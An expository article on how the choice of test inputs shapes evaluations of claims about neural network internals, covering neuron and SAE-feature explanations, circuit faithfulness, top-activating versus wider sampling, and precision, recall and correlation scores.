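# Choosing inputs to test claims about the internals of neural networks

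## What a claim about a model's internals predicts

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of AI research that tries to explain how a trained neural network produces its outputs by working out what its parts do. Training forms those parts by adjusting millions or billions of numbers until the network performs well, so researchers have to discover afterwards what they do. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) divides that work into three steps: break the network into components, describe what each component does, and test whether the description is correct. Testing mostly means running the network on some inputs and checking whether the component behaves as described. The choice of inputs determines which mistakes the test can catch, so a description can match the component's behaviour on thousands of inputs and still be wrong in a way that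 none of them could have revealed.

### Neurons, features and circuits

A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. For each input, a neuron computes a number called its activation, and researchers usually call the neuron active when that number is above zero. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, so a neuron has one activation for each token in a sentence. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) examined neurons in the 2019 language model GPT-2 XL for which the later model GPT-4 had written short explanations. One explanation was "years, specifically four-digit years", and the neuron it described was active on "1959" in a sentence about Castro taking power in Cuba.

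Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers also look for features, which are directions in the network's activations that they propose each represent one property of the input. Each direction is in effect a fixed weighted mix of many neurons. The usual tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a large set. The rewriting loses information, sometimes a lot of it. Sharkey and colleagues cite a case in which inserting an SAE with 16 million features into GPT-4 made its predictions only as good as those of a model trained with a tenth as much computing power.

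*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) describes a feature from an SAE for GPT-2 small, the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2. A public catalogue lists this feature, number 17,491 of 24,576, as responding to cryptographic keys. In 300 test sentences about people handing things to one another, the feature was almost inactive except in the 45 that mentioned "the keys", and those sentences had nothing to do with encryption.

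GPT-2 small also got 42 of those 45 sentences wrong, which suggested that the feature was causing the errors. Moghadasi and Ghaderi tested this by ablating the feature. Ablating a component means replacing its activation with zero or an average, so that it no longer carries information about the particular input, and seeing how the output changes. With the feature ablated, the model got two sentences right instead of three. So the feature accompanied the errors but did not cause them on its own, though several features together, or something in an earlier layer, might still be responsible. Huang and colleagues make the same distinction between information that a network encodes and information that it uses, and observing activations can only establish that information is encoded.

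A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers say carries out a task. The best-known example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied how GPT-2 small continues sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The task, called indirect object identification, is to predict "Mary", the indirect object, rather than "John", the giver. Wang and colleagues generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and items. GPT-2 small ranked the right name above the giver's 99.3% of the time across 100,000 of these sentences.

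Their explanation is a three-step procedure: find all the names so far, discard any that occurs twice, and output the remaining name. They attributed it to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, the components that move information from one position in the text to another. Some of these heads detect the repeated name, others steer attention away from it, and others copy the remaining name to the output.

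Such a claim is usually measured by faithfulness, which is how closely the circuit reproduces the full network's behaviour when everything outside the circuit is ablated. Wang and colleagues compared the scores that the model gives to the two names before it turns scores into probabilities. In the full model, the right name led by 3.56 on average. When they ablated the attention heads outside the circuit and left the network's other layers intact, the lead shrank by 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of it. The ablation also required a choice of inputs. They replaced each ablated head's activation with its average over sentences built on the same template but with three unrelated names, because an average over the original sentences would have preserved the fact that one name is repeated, which the circuit is supposed to detect.

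### From a description to a prediction

The claim "this neuron detects years" predicts that the neuron is active on inputs that mention a year and inactive on all others. Huang and colleagues write this as a condition on every input *q* in a test set: *a*(*q*) > 0 if and only if *q* belongs to the set of strings that the explanation describes, where *a*(*q*) is the neuron's activation. Either prediction can fail without the other. Both failed for the GPT-2 XL neuron with the "four-digit years" explanation. The neuron was inactive on "2003" in a phrase about re-entry and active in a sentence about revamping a website.

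Precision and recall measure how well the two halves of the prediction hold. An explanation's precision is the share of inputs fitting it that activate the neuron, and its recall is the share of inputs activating the neuron that fit it. Neither can be calculated until someone decides which inputs fit, and ordinary English leaves that open. If the explanation is "years between 2000 and 2003", then "2001" fits, but so does "the year before 2002", and speakers disagree about whether "between" includes the endpoints. No finite list covers every possible input that fits, so whoever runs the test has to choose a list.

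A circuit claim covers a whole class of inputs. The three-step procedure is supposed to work for any two names in any sentence of the right form, and it also predicts how the model will behave on sentences of a slightly different form. If the model works by discarding repeated names, then repeating both names should make it choose the wrong one more often. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before John hands over the drink. GPT-2 small rated the wrong name as more likely 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.7% on the ordinary sentences. When the inserted sentence mentioned John instead, the rate was 0.4%, so the extra length did not cause the errors.

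This is good evidence that repetition matters to the model, but weaker evidence for the procedure as stated. That procedure would discard both names and have nothing left to output, yet the model still preferred the right name in about 77% of cases. Wang and colleagues say that some heads attend to the additional mention in a way their analysis does not cover.

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, complained that much of the field did not state its claims in a form that could fail at all. They objected in particular to vivid pictures and single examples, which give a feeling of comprehension whether or not they are representative. To show what they wanted, they took one idea through four versions:

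- "Feature-selective neurons are the foundation" of network function. Nothing could refute this, because nobody has said what the alternative would look like.
- If such selectivity is important, researchers should find feature-selective neurons. This could be false, but finding some proves little.
- Ablating such neurons should lower the network's accuracy. Here there is an experiment and a predicted result.
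- Ablating neurons selective for curves, say, should lower accuracy on images of round objects, in proportion to how selective the neurons are. Leavitt and Morcos set this against a rival hypothesis in which the network relies more on selectivity spread across many neurons.

The last version is better largely because it specifies the inputs on which the model should do worse. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) think that causal methods now come closer to this standard than descriptive ones, but that many current claims fall short of it because interventions disturb several behaviours at once, work on one input but fail on a similar one, or leave several features that would explain the behaviour equally well.

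### Four choices in any test

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a brain-imaging study in which standard analyses of a dead fish found regions that seemed to respond to human emotions. It argues that an explanation of a network is a statistical estimate from a finite number of runs, and that it explains the network only together with a distribution of inputs. On that view, anyone who tests a claim has to choose the input population, the sampling rule, the number of inputs and the score.

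The input population is the set of inputs, with their frequencies, that the claim is meant to cover. Lee and colleagues show why it matters with an imagined translation model. In its training data, every doctor is male and every man is a doctor. One of the model's neurons drives the choice of the masculine "el" in Spanish, and it could be responding either to doctors or to males. Both readings make the same prediction for every training sentence, so testing more sentences of that kind can't separate them, but a sentence about a male teacher would. The difference has some practical importance, because if the neuron responds to doctors, the model is inferring gender from profession.

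How often each kind of input appears also affects the result. Moghadasi and Ghaderi drew the objects in their indirect-object sentences from a list of eight that earlier researchers had treated as interchangeable. GPT-2 small failed on 93.3% of the sentences with "the keys" and 7.5% of the rest. Its overall accuracy was 79.7%, but would have been about 93% without the sentences containing "the keys".

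The sampling rule is how the researcher draws test inputs from the population or constructs them. Huang and colleagues used two, which expose different errors. To test whether a neuron is active on everything its explanation describes, they had a language model list 20 words or phrases that fit the explanation and put each into a sentence. To test whether it is active on nothing else, they searched a large body of text for passages that activated the neuron and checked whether those passages fitted the explanation.

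Testing a description on 20 phrases can reveal that it is badly wrong but will often miss a rare exception. A set of 100,000 sentences generated from templates gives a very precise average, but no evidence about sentences outside those templates.

The scoring rule can change the measured success rate as much as anything else. Wang and colleagues counted a success whenever the model scored the right name above the giver's, and they got 99.3%. Moghadasi and Ghaderi required the model's actual next word to be the right name, and they got 79.7% for the same model on nominally the same task. Some of that gap may come from the different templates and objects. But Wang and colleagues also report that the right name received an average probability of only 49%, low enough that a third word could often come first, and only the stricter rule counts that as a failure.

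### Inputs that form a claim and inputs that test it

A test of a claim about a model's internals needs inputs that played no part in forming the claim. If a researcher reads fifty activating passages, notices that they all mention years and writes down "years" as the description, those passages can't test the description because it was based on them. Similarly, in causal experiments, a first round of interventions may help form a claim, but a later round is needed to test it.

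Moghadasi and Ghaderi drew two conclusions from 300 sentences, and only one held up on fresh inputs. The first was that "the keys" makes GPT-2 small fail, and the second was that feature 17,491 is the strongest correlate of failure. Statistical tests on the original data gave very small p-values for both. They then generated four new sets of 300 sentences. The failure rate on sentences with "the keys" stayed at 75% or above in every set, but feature 17,491 never ranked first again, and three other features took its place. Because all the sets came from the same generator, the surviving conclusion has been tested on new inputs of the same kind, which is a weaker test than trying a new kind of input.

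### The positive test strategy

Fresh inputs do not help if they all come from the part of the population where the claim is unlikely to fail. Psychologists identified this problem well before anyone applied it to neural networks. Wason (1960), in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 conformed to a rule he had in mind, and asked them to discover it by proposing other triples. He told them whether each triple conformed, and they were to announce a rule only when highly confident. The rule was "three numbers in increasing order".

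Six students announced the correct rule on their first attempt. Twenty-two announced a wrong rule first, most often that the numbers increase by two, and one never announced a rule. Those who were wrong had tried 3.68 triples on average, against 8.0 for those who were right, and 15 of the 22 had not proposed a single triple that conflicted with their own stated reasoning. A student who believes in "increasing by two" and tries 6, 8, 10 and then 20, 22, 24 will hear "yes" every time, however many such triples they try. Only a triple on which the student's rule and the true rule disagree, such as 2, 4, 7, exposes the mistake. Trying 6, 4, 2 does not help, because the answer is "no" under both rules.

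Wason's experiment became a standard illustration of confirmation bias. In *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, Klayman and Ha (1987) thought this diagnosis too simple. They argued that people follow a positive test strategy, examining cases where they expect the property to occur or know it has occurred. Whether this is a mistake depends on how the guessed rule relates to the true one. Wason chose a true rule that covered every case fitting the guess "increasing by two", so those cases could never refute the guess. If the true rule had been "consecutive even numbers", the same guess would have been too broad, and trying 1, 3, 5 would have refuted it at once, while cases outside the guess could never have refuted it.

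They also gave conditions under which positive tests are more likely to find a counterexample. The property should be rare, meaning it holds for less than half of the population, and the guess should cover about as many cases as the property does. The same reasoning applies to a neuron. Suppose that it is active on 100 of 10,000 inputs, that the explanation also fits 100, and that 80 inputs are in both groups. Then 20 inputs fit the explanation without activating the neuron, and 20 activate it without fitting. A random input that fits the explanation has a 20% chance of exposing an error, while one that does not fit has a chance of 20 in 9,900, or about 0.2%. In general, if the neuron is active on a share *p* of inputs and the explanation fits an equal share, a positive test is (1 − *p*)/*p* times as likely to find a counterexample as a negative test, which is 99 times for *p* = 1%. If the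 neuron is active on most inputs, the negative test is more likely to find one.

Klayman and Ha found that much the same advice holds when no rule is perfect, as is normally the case with neuron explanations. A single counterexample then lowers confidence in the explanation but does not refute it.

A researcher can test an explanation of a neuron on inputs that fit the explanation or on inputs that activate the neuron. Both are positive tests, but the first can reveal inputs that the explanation wrongly includes, and the second can reveal inputs that it misses.

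| Inputs examined | Error that can show up | Error that stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Fit the explanation | Too broad: the neuron is silent on some of them | Too narrow |
| Activate the neuron | Too narrow: some of them do not fit | Too broad |
| Do not fit the explanation | Too narrow, but rarely found if the neuron is seldom active | Too broad |
| Leave the neuron silent | Too broad, but rarely found if the explanation seldom fits | Too narrow |

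Wason's students used the method in the first row. A researcher who looks only at inputs that activate a neuron uses the method in the second, and so runs the opposite risk. For example, if a neuron is active only on years and the explanation is "numbers", every activating input contains a number and so supports the explanation, however many the researcher reads. The explanation has perfect recall but poor precision, because prices, page numbers and phone numbers don't activate the neuron. The researcher never sees those inputs. Huang and colleagues' test can catch both errors because its two sampling rules correspond to the first two rows.

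Unlike Wason's students, who could not know how much the true rule covered, researchers can use a large sample of text to count how often a neuron is active and estimate how often the explanation fits. If the explanation fits 5% of inputs and the neuron is active on 0.5%, the explanation's precision on that population cannot exceed 10%, even if it fits every activating example.

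## What the strongest-activating examples leave out

To learn what a neuron does, researchers usually start with the inputs that activate it most. These inputs cannot show that an explanation is too broad, and they don't represent the full range of inputs that activate the neuron. Most activations are far weaker than the top few, and the inputs that produce weak activations are sometimes about a different subject.

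### The usual procedure

The standard way to explain a neuron or feature has four steps:

1. Run the network on a corpus, meaning a large collection of text or images, and record the activation on each input.
2. Rank the inputs by activation.
3. Read the top few, often ten or fifteen.
4. Write down what they have in common.

A language model can now read the examples and write an explanation of what a feature means. But the automated pipelines described in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, still base these explanations on highly activating inputs.

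The choice of corpus limits what the strongest-activating examples can show. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) studied SAEs with 131,000 features for Google's model Gemma 2 9B. They ran 10 million tokens of web text through the model in short passages, and on average 15% of the features in a layer never activated. With a corpus closer to the SAEs' training data, only 1% stayed inactive. A feature that never activates has no top examples. Changing the corpus can also change the meaning that top examples suggest, as researchers found with a neuron in the language model BERT.

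Top examples also tend to share several features. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) gives the example of a neuron that responds to feathers. Its top images would probably show birds, so a viewer could not tell whether the neuron responds to feathers, beaks, claws or blue sky. Looking at lower-ranked images won't help if nearly everything with feathers in the corpus is a bird.

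Many researchers also use top examples to check the description. *CLIP-Dissect* (2022) labels neurons in image models with common English words. Three raters per neuron saw the 10 most activating images and rated on a five-point scale how well the label matched them. On average, they agreed with the labels.

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) shows that asking raters whether a label fits a neuron's top images measures only recall, the share of the neuron's activating inputs that the label fits. The label "animal" would get a perfect score for a neuron that is active only on pets. The check also measures recall incompletely, because raters don't see the images that activate the neuron more weakly.

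### How the range of activations changes a correlation

Researchers often score an explanation of a neuron by having a language model use it to predict the neuron's activation on each input, then computing the correlation between the predicted and real activations. This score depends on how widely the activations in the test set vary.

Statisticians call the problem range restriction. Let *ρ* be the correlation in the whole population, and let *u* be the standard deviation of activations in the sample divided by their standard deviation in the population. If the researcher selects inputs by activation alone, the expected correlation in a large sample is

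*r* = *ρu* / √(1 − *ρ*² + *ρ*²*u*²)

The formula comes from splitting the variance of the predictions into a part explained by the activation, *ρ*², and unrelated error, 1 − *ρ*². Changing the spread of activations multiplies the explained part by *u*² but does not change the error. The squared correlation in the sample is then the explained part's share of the new total.

For an explanation with *ρ* = 0.6, a share of 0.36 of the variance follows the activation and 0.64 does not. In a sample with *u* = 0.3, such as a set of inputs with similar activations, the first part shrinks to 0.032, about 5% of the total, and *r* is about 0.22. In a sample with *u* = 3, the first part grows to 3.24, or 84% of the total, and *r* is about 0.91. Tests that mix top and random examples can produce such a sample because they combine very high activations with very low ones. The choice of inputs alone moves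 the score from poor to excellent for the same neuron and explanation.

The formula assumes that the average prediction rises linearly with the activation and that the predictions scatter around that line by the same amount at every level (constant variance). SAE features violate both assumptions. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) describes SAEs for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet in which a training penalty keeps all but a very small fraction of features at zero on most inputs. According to Paulo and colleagues, a typical feature activates in less than 0.01% of contexts. They suggest that a prediction with two values, zero when the feature is inactive and the feature's average active value otherwise, would capture most of the variance.

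A hypothetical example shows how badly the formula can then fail. Suppose a feature is active on one input in 1,000, with activations spread evenly between 0 and 10, and an explanation predicts perfectly whether the feature is active but nothing about how strongly. Over the whole population, the correlation between predicted and actual activations is 0.87. On the active inputs alone, the correlation is undefined because the explanation always makes the same prediction. But the formula gives 0.999 for these inputs, because the standard deviation of their activations is about 16 times that of the population, where nearly all activations are zero.

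The formula helps explain why scores from differently chosen samples aren't comparable, but for sparse features it is no use for converting one score into another.

### What neurons do at weaker activations

A narrow sample would matter less if a neuron affected the model's output mainly on its top inputs. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, tested this on ResNet-50, an image classifier, with the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a set of labelled photographs. They ablated one neuron at a time by setting its activation to zero. For each image, they measured how much this changed the model's accuracy and its loss, a measure of how wrong its predicted probabilities are, and averaged the two changes to get the neuron's impact. They then ranked the images by activation and added up the impact from the top, ignoring whether the neuron had helped or hurt.

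| Images, ranked by activation | Share of impact, all layers | First layer | Last group of layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 15 (0.03%) | 0.258% | 0.054% | 0.319% |
| Top 100 (0.2%) | 1.52% | 0.32% | 2.01% |
| Top 1,000 (2%) | 10.2% | 2.7% | 13.6% |
| Top 5,000 (10%) | 31.4% | 12.4% | 39.4% |
| Top 25,000 (50%) | 77.5% | 55.2% | 84.6% |

MILAN, an automatic method for describing neurons, uses 15 images. Oikarinen and Weng's own method, CLIP-Dissect, uses 100. Each of the top 15 images had, on average, almost nine times the impact of a typical image, but they are so few that their combined share is tiny. A description could fit those 15 perfectly without covering any of the inputs behind 99.7% of what the neuron does.

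These percentages don't carry over to SAE features. Setting a feature to zero changes nothing on an input where it was already zero, so all of its effect comes from the small share of inputs that activate it. How much of that effect comes from strong rather than weak activations is an open question.

Leaving out the other inputs would be harmless if they resembled the top ones. To check, Oikarinen and Weng divided the range from zero to each neuron's highest activation into eight equal intervals and counted how many images of each kind fell into each one. Neuron 136 in ResNet-50 responded most strongly to snowmobiles, skis and sleds, but at lower activations it responded to dog-like animals. Methods based on the top images described the snow and missed the animals. Neuron 140 responded to birds throughout the range, though to different birds at different levels, so a description based on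 its top images would be incomplete but not misleading.

La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, looked at how common such changes are. They used ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, and photographs in which people had labelled every region. They grouped each neuron's non-zero activations into five clusters, from lowest to highest. For each cluster, they then searched for the combination of up to three labels, such as "black OR blue OR sky", that best overlapped with the regions producing those activations.

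In the lowest activation cluster, 93% of the neurons got vague labels, mostly colours and backgrounds, compared with 37% in the second cluster and 1% or less in the upper three. An untrained network gets the same kind of label at every level, so these labels are what the search returns when it finds no pattern. Very weak activations therefore often have no nameable meaning for the top examples to miss, but activations in the middle of the range can. One neuron was active on streets in increasingly specific settings as the activation rose, while another was active on windmills, then closets, then amusement parks.

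La Rosa and colleagues inspected 128 neurons and judged that about 85% responded to unrelated things somewhere in their activation range, compared with 31% when they considered only the highest activations. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because a neuron counted as having a single meaning only if the labels of all its clusters were related, and a mismatch is more likely with five labels than with one. The researchers also warn that the judgement is subjective.

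Zimmermann and colleagues measured the effect on people's predictions without using written descriptions. Crowd workers saw nine images that strongly activated a neuron and nine at the opposite extreme, then chose which of two new images activated it more. When the new images also came from the extremes, people were right about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, across neurons from nine image models.

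For two of the models, they repeated the experiment with new images from the 99th, 95th and 85th percentiles of activation, but kept the reference images at the extremes. Accuracy fell sharply at the 99th percentile and further at the 95th and 85th. The 99th percentile is still a high activation, since only 10,000 images in a corpus of a million would activate the neuron more strongly. When the reference images were synthetic ones generated to activate the neuron as much as possible, accuracy dropped almost to chance. The neurons that people understood best at the extremes did not reliably remain easy to predict.

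The two new images were closer together in activation, so some of this drop may reflect a harder task rather than a change in what the neuron responds to. Zimmermann and colleagues defend the comparison on the grounds that activations tail off smoothly, with no separate peak at the top, so they expected the neuron to behave similarly across the range. This is weak support, because a smooth distribution of activations doesn't show what is in the images. The images that activate neuron 136 could change from dogs to snow without any gap in the activations. Whatever the cause of the drop, people who had seen only extreme examples were much worse at predicting ordinary ones.

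### Sampling the whole range

Researchers can include weaker activations in several ways, which give very different samples. Suppose a neuron is active on 1,000 inputs, with activations between 0 and 10. Of these, 900 are below 2, 80 are between 2 and 4, 15 are between 4 and 6, four are between 6 and 8, and one is above 8. An explanation fits all 100 inputs above 2 but only 300 of the 900 below, so its true recall is 40%. The table gives the average result for a researcher who can check only 50 inputs.

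| Sampling rule | Share of sample with activation above 2 | Recall in the sample |
|---|---|---|
| Top 50 | 100% | 100% |
| 50 at random from the active inputs | 10% | 40% |
| By quantile: 5 from each tenth of the ranking | 10% | 40% |
| By equal intervals: up to 10 from each of five | 71% | 81% |
| By importance: 50 draws, with chances proportional to squared activation | 60% | 74% |

Quantile sampling takes the same number of inputs from each equal-sized slice of the ranking. Like random sampling, it reproduces the mix of active inputs on average, but it also guarantees that every slice is represented. The drawback is that most of the sample comes from a small part of the activation scale. Here, 45 of the 50 inputs have activations below 2. For a sparse feature, the researcher has to remove the inactive inputs before slicing the ranking, because otherwise almost every slice would contain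 only zeros.

Equal-interval sampling divides the activation scale instead of the ranking, as Oikarinen and Weng did for neuron 136. It over-represents strong activations, because few inputs have them. In the example, an input between 4 and 6 is 60 times as likely to enter the sample as one below 2. This helps show how a neuron's behaviour changes with its activation, but the upper intervals have few inputs to sample. The top two contain five in total, so any pattern there is based on very few cases.

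Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks*, compared the two rules for choosing points along directions in an image model's activation space, and generated a picture for each point. Points spaced by quantile crowded near zero, where most activations lie. The researchers judged by eye that equally spaced points gave more informative pictures. They were choosing points to visualise rather than inputs from a dataset. The result supports using equal intervals to explore a neuron, but has little bearing on how to estimate a score.

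A sample that over-represents some inputs can still give a correct estimate if the researcher knows by how much. With equal intervals, the researcher weights each interval by its share of the active inputs. The lowest interval then contributes one third of 90%, or 30%, and the other four contribute all of the remaining 10%, which brings the estimate back to 40%.

Importance sampling makes this correction for each input separately. If ordinary random sampling would select an input with probability *p*, but the researcher drew it with probability *q*, the input gets a weight of *p*/*q*. In the last row of the table, where each input's activation is the midpoint of its interval, an input with activation 9 is 81 times as likely to be drawn as one with activation 1, and counts for 1/81 as much. The corrected average is again 40%. The method fails if some inputs have no chance of selection, so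 no weighting can correct a sample of only the top examples.

Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, used importance sampling to estimate the correlation between a neuron's activation and the presence of the concept in its explanation. Random sampling works poorly because most concepts are rare. A small random sample may contain no lizards, for example, and so can't show whether a neuron responds to them. They favoured images that strongly activated the neuron and that SigLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a piece of text, rated as likely to contain the concept. They added a small constant so that every image had some chance of selection.

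Their method needed about 30 times fewer labels than random sampling to reach a similar error, both in simulations with known labels and in a trial with paid raters. The trial covered only five neurons, chosen because their concepts were clear. Sampling by squared activation alone was less efficient but still much better than random sampling. With two raters each labelling 90 images, the cost fell to $0.72 per explanation, and the expected error was 12% to 16% of the true correlation, depending on how the ratings were combined.

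Oikarinen and colleagues then compared five ways of explaining neurons in two image models, using 100 neurons from each. Linear Explanations, a 2024 method by two members of the team, had the highest average correlation, at 0.19. It describes a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts chosen to predict its activations over the whole range. Two newer methods that use language models to describe highly activating images scored about 0.12. The researchers think the focus on high activations made those descriptions too specific, but they also blame inconsistent quality. The comparison can't separate these causes because the methods differ in many other ways.

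### Explanations written from wider samples

Paulo and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison that changed only the examples. For each of more than 500 SAE features from Gemma 2 9B, they gave a language model 40 short texts that activated the feature and asked it for an explanation. The texts were either the strongest-activating texts, a random sample of all activating texts, or a sample drawn evenly from the activation quantiles.

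They tested each explanation on 100 texts that activated the feature, ten from each tenth of its activation range, and 100 that did not. In the detection test, a second language model is given the explanation and predicts which texts activate the feature. In the fuzzing test, the model is given texts with some tokens marked and predicts whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate the feature. The third test ranks the texts by how similar their embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning) are to the explanation's. An explanation of a different feature scores about 0.51 on all three tests. The table gives the median scores.

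| Examples used to write the explanation | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random activating texts | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Evenly from quantiles | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Top texts | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.70 |

The wider samples did better on two tests and worse on the third. The differences were small compared with the variation between features. For example, the middle half of the fuzzing scores ran from 0.64 to 0.83 for top examples and from 0.69 to 0.87 for quantiles. Random and quantile sampling performed almost identically, as expected, since both give the same mix of activations on average.

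Explanations written from top examples and those written from wider samples had similar medians but made different kinds of error. Explanations from top examples were better at rejecting texts that did not activate the feature, but they missed more of the texts that activated it weakly. Paulo and colleagues point out that a test on top examples alone would have hidden this weakness. Explanations from wider samples lost less accuracy towards the bottom of the activation range.

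They also describe one feature that was explained much better from the wider sample and another that was explained much worse. The language model explained the first feature from its top examples as the concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects. When given a random sample, it added informal words such as "buff" and the name "Buffy". Detection accuracy rose from 0.74 to 0.93, although the new explanation sounds less sensible. This suggests that the feature responds partly to spelling, which a person reading only the top examples would have had no reason to suspect.

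For the other feature, the top examples produced the better explanation. They were clearly about food, especially leftovers, and the explanation based on them had a detection accuracy of 0.89. Given a random sample, the model missed the pattern and wrote a vague explanation about prepositions, articles and words for possession or quantity, which scored 0.54, barely better than guessing. Wider samples show more of what the feature does, but the explainer has to find the pattern among weaker and more varied examples.

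### When top examples are enough

The best argument for top examples is that they often make a pattern easy to see, as with the food feature. They also take little compute and storage, because a single pass through the corpus finds them for every neuron and the researcher needs to store only a short list for each. Zimmermann and colleagues found that real top images helped people more than synthetic ones for every model where they tested both.

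Top examples may describe SAE features better than neurons, because a feature is more likely to have a single meaning. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest this, though their crowdsourced study covered only neurons. Paulo and colleagues' results are broadly consistent with it, since using top examples lowered median detection and fuzzing scores by only two to four percentage points. But the buffer feature also came from an SAE, and its detection score fell by 19 points, which a researcher could not have predicted from its top examples.

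Top examples are therefore good for forming hypotheses but poor for testing them. For neuron 136, a researcher could reasonably propose "snow and skiing" from the top images. Looking at ten images from each of the eight activation intervals would then be enough to find the dog images.

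## How the mix of active and inactive inputs changes the score

Sampling the whole activation range shows what an explanation misses, but it yields only inputs that activate the neuron. To find out whether an explanation is too broad, researchers also need inputs on which the neuron is inactive. These are easy to find because nearly all SAE features are inactive on most text, but almost all of them are unrelated to the explanation. If a test is filled with unrelated text, an explanation can get a nearly perfect score even if the neuron is inactive on half of the inputs that fit the explanation.

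### Precision, recall and combined scores

Oikarinen and colleagues' *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* illustrates the problem with six photographs: two of dogs and one each of a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. An imaginary neuron is active on the dogs and the cat. The right explanation is "pet", while "dog" is too narrow and "animal" is too broad.

Let TP be the number of inputs that fit the explanation and activate the neuron, FP the number that fit without activating it, and FN the number that activate it without fitting. Then:

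- precision = TP / (TP + FP)
- recall = TP / (TP + FN)
- F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), the harmonic mean of precision and recall

Intersection over union (IoU) is TP / (TP + FP + FN), and it always ranks explanations in the same order as F1. Correlation compares the neuron's activations with a list of ones and zeros that records which inputs fit the explanation.

The correlation for "animal" is undefined on the six photographs because "animal" fits all of them, and correlation requires variation. Adding six photographs of furniture makes the correlation defined. Precision, recall and F1 stay the same because furniture neither activates the neuron nor fits any of the explanations.

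| Explanation | Precision | Recall | F1 | Correlation, with furniture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 1 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 0.50 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.58 |

Recall gives "animal" and "pet" the same perfect score, and precision gives "dog" and "pet" the same perfect score. F1 and correlation both score "pet" highest. Some papers swap the terms precision and recall because they treat the neuron as a detector of the concept, rather than the explanation as a prediction about the neuron. F1, IoU and correlation are the same either way.

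Precision depends on how many inactive inputs the test contains, and recall does not. Suppose that the neuron is active on a share *p* of the inputs, that the explanation has recall *r*, and that it wrongly fits a share *f* of the inactive inputs. Then

precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

With *r* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.05, precision is 95% in a test set with equal numbers of active and inactive inputs. In ordinary text, if the neuron is active on one input in 1,000, the same explanation of the same neuron has a precision of less than 2%.

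### Scoring on five top and five random excerpts

The best-known automated score comes from Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, the OpenAI project that produced the GPT-4 explanations of GPT-2 XL. Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, describe how it collected examples and wrote explanations, and Huang and colleagues give the make-up of the test set. The procedure was:

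1. Run 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens from the model's training data through GPT-2 XL, and find the five with the highest activation on any single token.
2. Show GPT-4 those excerpts with their activations, and ask it for a short explanation.
3. Give GPT-4 only the explanation, and have it predict the neuron's activation on every token of ten other excerpts. Five of these contain top activations and five are random.
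4. Compute the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

Researchers call the rule in the third step top-and-random sampling. According to *Automated Interpretability*, a set of course notes by Atkinson and Feucht (2024), they use it because neurons are rarely active on random text, so a purely random test set has few activations to predict. Scores were generally low on random text and higher with top-and-random sampling. Anthropic later used the same rule for SAE features, but correlated the ranks of activations instead of their raw values.

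According to OpenAI's summary of the project, the vast majority of explanations scored poorly, but over 1,000 neurons had an explanation that scored at least 0.8. OpenAI takes such a score to mean that, according to GPT-4, the explanation accounts for most of what the neuron does on the inputs that activate it most strongly. This is a narrower claim than saying that the explanation predicts when the neuron is active.

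Bills and colleagues knew that some explanations were too broad. They credit Leo Gao with noticing this first and with discovering a "don't stop" neuron. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, uses the word "stop" to show why such explanations can still score well. If a neuron is active on "stop" only after "don't", a simulator that marks every "stop" will be right on all the top excerpts. It will be wrong only on other uses of "stop", and five random excerpts are unlikely to contain one.

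EleutherAI's detection test, described earlier, measures recall better because its active passages come from every tenth of the activation range. But its 20 inactive passages are still chosen at random, and most of them won't contain "stop" either. The fuzzing score on Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of features, has a similar weakness. It marks random tokens in the inactive passages, and a random token is seldom easy to mistake for a correct one.

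### An audit of the best-scoring explanations

Huang and colleagues tested how reliable high scores were. About 1,700 neurons, or 0.6% of those in GPT-2 XL, had explanations scoring at least 0.8, and the researchers randomly sampled 300 of them. For each, they ran the two tests described earlier, using GPT-3.5 to write sentences that fit the explanation and to judge whether activating passages fit it. When they checked GPT-3.5's work by hand, they found over 95% of the sentences valid and removed the rest.

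Precision averaged 0.64, recall 0.50 and F1 0.56. The explanations carried information, because pairing them with randomly chosen neurons gave an F1 of zero. But a user relying on one would be wrong about a third of the time when predicting activity, and would miss half of the inputs that activated the neuron. For example, GPT-4 described one neuron as responding to "the word 'most' and words related to comparison". The neuron was active on a sentence about "most people" and inactive on one about "the most talented artist".

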